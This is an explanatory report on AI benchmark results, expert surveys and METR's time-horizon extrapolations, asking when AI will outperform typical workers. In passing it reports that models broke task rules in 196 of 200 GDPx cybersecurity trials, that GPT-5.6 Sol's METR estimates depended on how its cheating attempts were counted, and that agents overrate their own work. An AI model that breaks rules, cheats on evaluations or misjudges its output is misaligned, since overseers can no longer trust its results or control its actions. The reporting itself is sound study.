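Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These results contrast sharply with those of GDPval, which also includes lawyers and financial analysts. But 12% is not an estimate for office work in general, because SemiAnalysis deliberately chose fields where automation would pay best, and 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. The start-ups have a reason to prefer tasks that current models fail, because AI companies need data for those tasks. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra comes first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters intervened, are excluded.

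Because the models fail most tasks, the cost per completed task is much higher than the cost per task attempted. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51 per task and succeeded 12% of the time, so each completed task cost about $430. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16 per task, or about $150 per completed task.

Scores are much higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59.3% for the model, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on the test's partial-credit measure. DevStyleR quotes Mercor's chief executive as saying that GPT-5.4 led the ranking on APEX-Agents, the company's test of professional-services work. That ranking compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how close GPT-5.4 is to a professional.

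### Operating a computer by screen

Much office software has no convenient way for another program to control it, so an AI agent may have to look at the screen, click and type as a person would. OSWorld tests this skill. DevStyleR gives human performance on a version called OSWorld-Verified as 72.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, and OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

OSWorld 2.0 is harder for the models than the earlier test, and GPT-5.5 scored only 47.5% on it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection, and it labels the result a partial score. The result is not directly comparable to the human score of 72.4%, which comes from the earlier test.

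A partial-credit score can be far higher than the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent has to update ten customer records in each task and always gets nine right. It scores 90% with partial credit, but zero if only fully correct tasks count. Another agent might complete nine out of ten tasks perfectly and do nothing on the tenth, which gives it 90% on both measures. An employer would usually prefer the second agent, though both score 90% with partial credit. Converting one kind of score into the other therefore requires the results for each task.

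TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a newer score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic reported that score itself, on another version of the test, so the 17-point rise in two months isn't a reliable measure of progress. AutomationBench, a test of using software tools, shows recent progress more clearly. The best score in OpenAI's tables was 18.1% in July and 41.4% in September, and Anthropic's November table lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

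| Test | Work | Human comparison | What counts | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Short tasks from 44 occupations | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Winning or tying in a blind comparison | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer who did the project | A client would accept it as at least as good | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
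| GDPx | Long tasks in 11 fields | None in the ranking | Completing the task | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | Human score of 72.4% | Completing the task | 78.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operating a desktop computer | None in OpenAI's table | Partial credit | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why models pass short tasks and fail projects

One explanation is that small error rates compound over linked tasks, as in the bookkeeper's month. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, an AI that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time finishes the project correctly 67% of the time (0.98^20). The consultancy Signal65 makes a similar calculation for IT work, where a model that completes 98.6% of single jobs completes about 90% of five-step workflows.

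Errors are often not independent, though. An AI that misreads the brief may get several steps wrong for the same reason, which concentrates its mistakes in fewer projects. An AI with 98% reliability on each of 20 steps should complete between 60% and 98% of its projects, depending on how its mistakes are distributed. It would complete 98% if all its mistakes fell in the same projects, and 60% if no project had more than one mistake, because 40% of projects (20 times 2%) would then have one.

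Fable 5 completed about 16% of the projects. Independent errors would produce that rate if each project took about 91 steps with a 98% success rate per step, or 20 steps at 91%. Both are possible, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. If the number of steps were the main problem, longer projects should fail more often. Working hours are an imperfect measure of how many steps an AI needs, since it can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Even so, the result suggests that the kind of work matters more than its length.

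A more likely reason is that many projects include at least one thing that AI does badly. An agent redesigning a bathroom might write an excellent description and calculate the dimensions correctly, but still fail because it can't build a decent 3D model. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled person can do quickly but current models can't do. GDPval tasks are less likely to require such skills, because the end product is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

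Agents are also bad at noticing when their work isn't good enough. The Center for AI Safety says they tend to be too optimistic about it, which is why it added the second agent as a critic. When it tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. Judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it, so the AI judge had trouble with the same skills as the AI worker. People often notice a mistake they made halfway through a project and go back to fix it, but an agent that misses its mistake will build the rest of the project on it.

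Models also scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, so poor vision and clumsy use of software can't be the whole explanation. The results may differ from GDPval's partly because the agents have to work out for themselves which information matters, and strict marking could also contribute. On Harvey LAB-AA, a different legal test, one invented citation or other material factual error results in a score of zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK. GDPval's graders can prefer a document with a small error if the professional's version is worse overall. A client would probably accept some flaws too, but not an invented court case.

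### Is AI already better than the typical adult?

AI is probably already better than the median adult at most computer-based work. The median adult can't write a legal brief, build a financial model or animate an advertisement, so an AI that sometimes succeeds is better at each of these. Fable 5 failed 84% of projects on the RLI, but someone with no training in design or architecture would probably fail more. Recent models also score higher than the human testers on OSWorld-Verified, which puts them ahead of the median adult too, unless those testers were worse with computers than the median adult.

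Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test of tasks that ordinary people already do for themselves, such as planning meals or finding a kindergarten after a move. About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The test has no human score for comparison, and most of the tasks aren't paid work. But the results make it less likely that AI's advantage over the typical adult is limited to specialist subjects.

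The exceptions are tasks people can do without training. Most adults could try a simple video game and say where it got stuck, or answer a customer's phone call and remember the conversation a month later. These tests include little work of that kind, so they overstate AI's lead if such work is a large part of what people do at a computer.

### Is AI already better than the typical worker?

AI probably already outperforms the typical person on short, well-specified tasks in documents, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5.5's GDPval score is hard to explain otherwise, and later models are better. AI does not yet outperform the typical person on whole projects. The best result on the RLI is 15.8%, and although newer models would probably do better, their GDPx scores make it unlikely that they complete most long professional tasks.

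Unreliability also makes it harder to replace workers with AI. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet analysis correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so an employer who didn't know in advance which questions those were would need someone to check every answer. In a set of 200 cybersecurity trials for GDPx, the models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196, which would soon cause an employee to lose her job even if her work was good.

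AI does not yet outperform the typical worker at computer-based work as a whole. It may already do so at most tasks that someone can describe in a page of instructions and hand over with the right files.

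## What dates do expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets give?

Expert surveys and forecasting panels give dates from about 2030 to the end of the century for AI that matches or beats people at work. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Few surveys include a question about the typical worker. Most are about something much harder, such as AI beating people at every task or outperforming the top tenth of professionals. Dates such as 2042 or 2050 in these surveys are for those harder achievements, and the same experts would presumably expect AI to outperform the typical worker at most computer-based work sooner.

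### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The 2,778 researchers who took part had all published in one of six leading conferences and journals the previous year.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the results could be skewed if people with unusual views were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ* that AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid mainly attracting people worried about AI. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, but those who did expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, which would make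 the survey's date slightly too late. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

The survey has two questions about human-level AI. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is about full automation of labour, when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

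Half the respondents name the years by which they put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2047, although only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then.

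In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The HLMI date depended heavily on the question format. Respondents who named years expected to wait 17 years for an even chance, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates expected to wait 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

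The newest AI Impacts survey moved both dates closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

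The 2042 date comes from answers that researchers gave in December 2024, before they had seen the agents that companies released in 2025. AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026.

### Why the dates for tasks and jobs differ

Respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey, and the two earlier surveys found a similar gap. Yet full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

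Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for occupations. But this would explain most of the 56-year gap only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely.

The order of the questions may have had a larger effect. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that occupation in mind when they gave their date for all occupations, whereas researchers asked about "every task" may have pictured ordinary tasks.

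Respondents may also have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work. The occupations they expected to be automated last are some evidence against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare came third, and construction wasn't in the top five. If respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, more of them would probably have named manual trades such as plumbing. As computer scientists, they may also have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

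Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instructions and estimated when companies would actually replace everyone. Adoption would then have to take several times as long as Scott Alexander's median estimate of ten years. His estimate covers only half of knowledge-work jobs, though, and replacing people in every job would take longer.

The later dates also depend on the method. Half the respondents usually gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years ahead, so for them a date such as 2116 comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond their answers.

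AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the other one. The reanalysis combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate, which prevents people from choosing whichever date suits them. But if two groups give incompatible answers to nearly the same question, averaging them doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

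The forecasts for specific tasks are another reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. If researchers based the general dates on their expectations about particular skills, the two kinds of forecast should have moved by more similar amounts. The general dates are probably closer to overall impressions, which the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 could easily have changed.

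Both questions also cover physical work, so an AI that did all computer-based work better than any person would not count as HLMI if it couldn't wire a house. The 2023 respondents expected it to be another 17 years before AI could do that.

### Surveys that ask about most work

One of the oldest survey questions also comes closest to asking about the typical person. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050. The wording is ambiguous, because a typical human can't practise law, for example. Respondents probably compared AI with a typical member of each profession, which would make the standard close to the typical worker's. But they answered about ten years before ChatGPT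 was released, so their date is of little use now.

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether the question is about most work or nearly all of it. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of those tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

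The same respondents expected that 60% of paid tasks could feasibly be automated by 2028. If the third or so of tasks that people can do remotely on a computer were the easiest to automate, this forecast implies that AI could do nearly all of them by 2028, which is as early as Mostaque's date. However, the respondents also thought that 21.5% of tasks could already be automated in 2018, when AI could do very little office work. They were evidently using a broad definition of automation, perhaps one that included ordinary software and factory machinery. The answers also varied by conference, with people at the one devoted to human-level AI giving earlier dates.

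A later survey again used a standard like HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do.

The most recent poll gives much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together these are 66%, so the median respondent expects AGI by about 2031.

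That is at least a decade earlier than AI Impacts' 2042, but the standard is lower and the researchers answered almost two years later. The sample is also small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, at least 18% must have held both views. Unless they thought the breakthrough had already happened, their forecasts depend on a future discovery, which is much harder to date than steady progress.

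### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same people, whereas AI Impacts invites a new sample for each survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

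The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates depend on two conditions that are easy to miss.

First, they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about a 40% chance overall (0.8 times 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers to two separate questions, which may come from different people.

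Second, AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. If an AI met the definition in 2040 but 60% of panellists refused to accept this until 2045, the correct answer would be 2045. Forecasts about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute once reported such a forecast as an ordinary probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. Someone who was sure of exactly that figure would see almost no chance of a majority saying so.

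The definition of AGI is demanding as well. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

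Unlike AI Impacts' questions, this one leaves out physical work, so it roughly matches computer-based work. But it sets a higher standard than the typical worker's performance. An AI that did better than the typical bookkeeper, programmer and translator, but worse than the best tenth of each, would not count. Nor would one that beat 95% of professionals in every office job except one. The question's cost standard is lower than AI Impacts'. A system that cost five times a bookkeeper's wage could count as AGI, even though her firm would have little reason to use it.

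The panel's forecasts for software tasks suggest how much a lower standard would bring the dates forward. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Experts expect AI to be fairly reliable at these day-long tasks about 20 years before it outperforms the best tenth of professionals at everything. They would probably expect it to outperform the typical worker sometime between those two dates.

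The panel's adoption forecasts are also cautious. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. It also reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts for points. People often cite it as a prediction market, though it isn't strictly one because nobody trades on it. Two of its best-known questions are about when a general AI system will exist.

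The easier question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), work out what pronouns refer to in ambiguous sentences, do well on the maths section of a US college entrance exam and master an old Atari game. The harder question requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with suspicious judges, get high marks in exams across many subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The median date for the harder question fell from around mid-century at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s by spring 2023.

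These dates are weak evidence of when AI will outperform the typical worker. The model car requirement could keep the harder question from resolving until years after AI has mastered office work. But an AI could also pass all the other tests and still be unable to get a missing bank statement from the bookkeeper's client.

Forecasters also have weak incentives to be accurate. They may wait a decade to find out whether they were right, and if they were wrong they lose only points. Using real money wouldn't necessarily solve this, since traders have little reason to tie up their savings for ten years to correct a mistaken price.

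### The dates side by side

The table gives the year by which each group thought there was an even chance, except for Cybernews, for which it gives the range containing the median answer.

| Source | Asked | Who answered | What AI must do | Date | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | Near the typical worker |
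| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2061; about 2138 | Far higher |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks; 99% | About 2043; about 2068 | Higher, and includes physical work |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | AI researchers | Every or almost every human task | 2060 | Far higher |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2060; 2164 | Far higher |
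| Metaculus, harder question | Spring 2023 | Volunteers | Four tests, including building a model car | Early 2030s | Hard to compare |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 | Far higher |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2042; 2098 | Far higher |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050; 2047, if before 2100 | Far higher |
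| Playtech (Cybernews poll) | October 2026 | 103 researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-educated person | 2029–2031 | Above the typical adult |

Only Müller and Bostrom asked about something close to the typical worker, and the answers they received are the oldest in the table. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will meet his standard of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but this is one person's estimate.

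### How earlier forecasts turned out

None of the dates forecast for general AI has arrived yet, except those of people who think AGI already exists, so only forecasts about narrower abilities can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones. The researchers gave even odds that AI could translate as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual speaker by 2024, write a good high-school history essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027.

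The essay forecast was about three years too late, since GPT-4 could write such essays in 2023. The translation forecast was roughly right or perhaps slightly late, but the exact year is debatable because the question covered most languages and most kinds of text. It is too early to score the truck forecast. Driverless trucks have carried freight in Texas, but a few motorway routes are a small part of a truck driver's job.

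In the survey, researchers estimated when AI would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as those players had. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol when the survey took place, but it had practised on vastly more games. People sometimes count Go as another missed forecast because they misremember the question.

Later forecasters made a bigger mistake about mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting and discussing risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. A single miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3%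 chance do sometimes happen. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts, so general forecasting skill evidently didn't help them much here.

The 2026 panel also underestimated the speed of progress. It forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

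Forecasts about work as a whole may have put automation too early. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed conference attendees, who expected that 40% of paid tasks could be automated by 2023. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that even in 2026, people could fully delegate only 2.5% of working time to AI agents. The comparison is loose because the second estimate leaves out robots and older kinds of automation. Still, forecasters may underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests and overestimate how quickly that makes whole jobs automatable. The gap between AI's scores on short tasks and on freelance projects fits this pattern.

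AI Impacts' HLMI date has become earlier with each survey, from 2061 to 2060, then 2047, then 2042. If researchers had made good use of the evidence each time, later surveys should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier, because anyone who expects to shorten their forecast next year should shorten it now. Three moves are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly, and the first was only a year. But AI has improved a great deal since December 2024, and the same researchers would probably give a date earlier than 2042 if asked today.

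## How is a date calculated from measured progress?

Forecasters can measure how quickly AI is improving and calculate when it will reach a chosen level, instead of asking people for a date. The best-known measurements are METR's. If the trend they show continues, AI will complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability between late 2027 and late 2029, much earlier than most of the survey dates. METR's trend can be used to date computer-based work in general only if long programming tasks are a good guide to everything else people do at a computer.

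### How METR measures progress

METR measures both easy and hard tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a type of file in a short list, which takes three seconds, to software projects that take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of them. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, so a task that takes a skilled person an hour counts as a one-hour task even if the AI finishes it in five minutes.

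AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. They usually succeeded less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models tested. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

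The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled roughly every seven months (about 207 and 204 days, respectively).

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

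### From a trend to a date

The waiting time follows from the doubling time:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In May 2026 the Mythos preview had the longest 80% horizon, at 3 hours and 6 minutes (3.1 hours). Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, the working time in a month, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. That target is about 54 times the Mythos preview's horizon, or 5.75 doublings. The table counts from 8 May 2026, when METR published the Mythos result, and includes three other targets for comparison.

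| Doubling time | 8 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | September 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Four months | October 2026 | July 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Seven months (trend since 2019) | February 2027 | July 2028 | September 2029 | October 2031 |

The middle date for a month-long task, April 2028, is very close to the end of Mostaque's thousand days, though he didn't publish a calculation like this one. The dates for eight-hour tasks are years earlier than 2030, the year the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for the same achievement.

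The 89 days come from 50% horizons, so applying them to an 80% horizon assumes that both grow at the same rate. They did in the original study, but may not have recently.

METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. It reports a pace of one doubling every four months on the original chart.

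*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares OpenAI's records of its own research tasks with the horizon that a general capability index would predict. Its figures put the predicted 80% horizon for the autumn at about nine hours, roughly in line with the seven or eight hours that four-month doublings from May would give by October. But this estimate is indirect, because it relies on the past relationship between index scores and horizons rather than on tests of a model on long tasks.

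### How reliable are the measurements?

METR has few long tasks. Its January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When a model completes many of the longest tasks, it is hard to tell how much longer a task it could complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

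Cheating makes the horizon harder to measure. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

The 3.1-hour figure is more reliable, because METR has many more tasks of about that length. The cognitive scientist Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are still plenty of tasks the best models can't do with 80% success. But 80% horizons also change unevenly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about the same as older models', even though its 50% horizon was a record. About half a year later, the 80% record was over three hours.

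Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the calculated date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than measured, and AI has been improving faster than the chart suggests.

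It is harder to know whether the recent pace will last. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably exaggerates the trend since 2024. Comparing two later models avoids this problem. By METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings at a little under four months each. Two models are a small sample, but the comparison is a reason to prefer a doubling time of four months to one of 89 days.

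*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Companies could scale this up very quickly when it used only a small part of their computing budget, but once it takes a large share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

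So far, though, people who relied on the slower trend have been too cautious. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which already allowed for some acceleration. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI could do a month-long task with 50% success was mid-2029. Starting from the 16 hours that Marcus cites for Mythos, a doubling every four months would now put that date at June 2027.

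### Is a month of programming the right target?

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and they are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program marks the answers, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes are costly. The bookkeeper in the earlier example, by contrast, has to get a missing statement from a client, and a mistake in a tax return could get that client fined.

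Kwa and colleagues checked whether messier tasks changed their result by rating tasks on 16 features, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. If that is true of office work too, the extrapolation has the right rate of improvement but starts from too high a level of ability.

METR's November results are less encouraging for tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with most code. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A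 lot of office work is somewhere in between.

The people METR timed were also new to the projects they worked on. When contractors did tasks from METR's own work, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The typical worker already knows her job, so measured against her, an AI with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours might have a horizon of 10 to 37 minutes. Making up the difference would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which at four months each would move the date for a month-long task from April 2028 to between January and August 2029.

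Records of real work support a correction of about this size. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were impossible or poorly explained. He argues that the METR chart therefore badly overstates what AI can do in practice. At OpenAI, the predicted horizon is 33 times the actual one. Unfamiliarity could explain a factor of up to 18, and the rest presumably comes from the messiness of real projects.

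The kind of task may matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are all technical tasks at one company, so success rates must vary more across all computer-based work.

The Remote Labor Index is a more serious problem for the method. Its freelance projects are closer to ordinary computer-based work than METR's tasks are, but AI's success rate on them doesn't fall as the projects take professionals longer. METR's curve needs that fall to locate the task length at which success drops below 80%, so without it there is no horizon to extrapolate.

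A month may also be too long a target. The bookkeeper's month consists of many short tasks, with some information to remember between them. An AI with a horizon of a day or two and a good memory might do her whole job. An AI might need a much longer horizon to replace an architect who works on one building for a year. Kwa and colleagues say that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as Ngo's one-month AGI, which would beat experts at most cognitive tasks.

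### A sudden surge or a gradual rise?

METR's results suggest that AI can go from almost never completing a kind of task to almost always completing it in a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) says that AI could catch workers unprepared if this pattern held across the economy. But it challenges the pattern and describes an alternative in which success rises gradually on tasks of all lengths at once.

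The two differ in β. With METR's typical value of 0.86, the chance of completing a given task rises from 20% to 80% as the horizon grows 25-fold, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months at the recent pace. If β were a third as large, the same rise would take more than four and a half years. AI would then complete some very long tasks early but keep failing at some short ones for years, so an employer would see steady improvement without an obvious moment to replace people.

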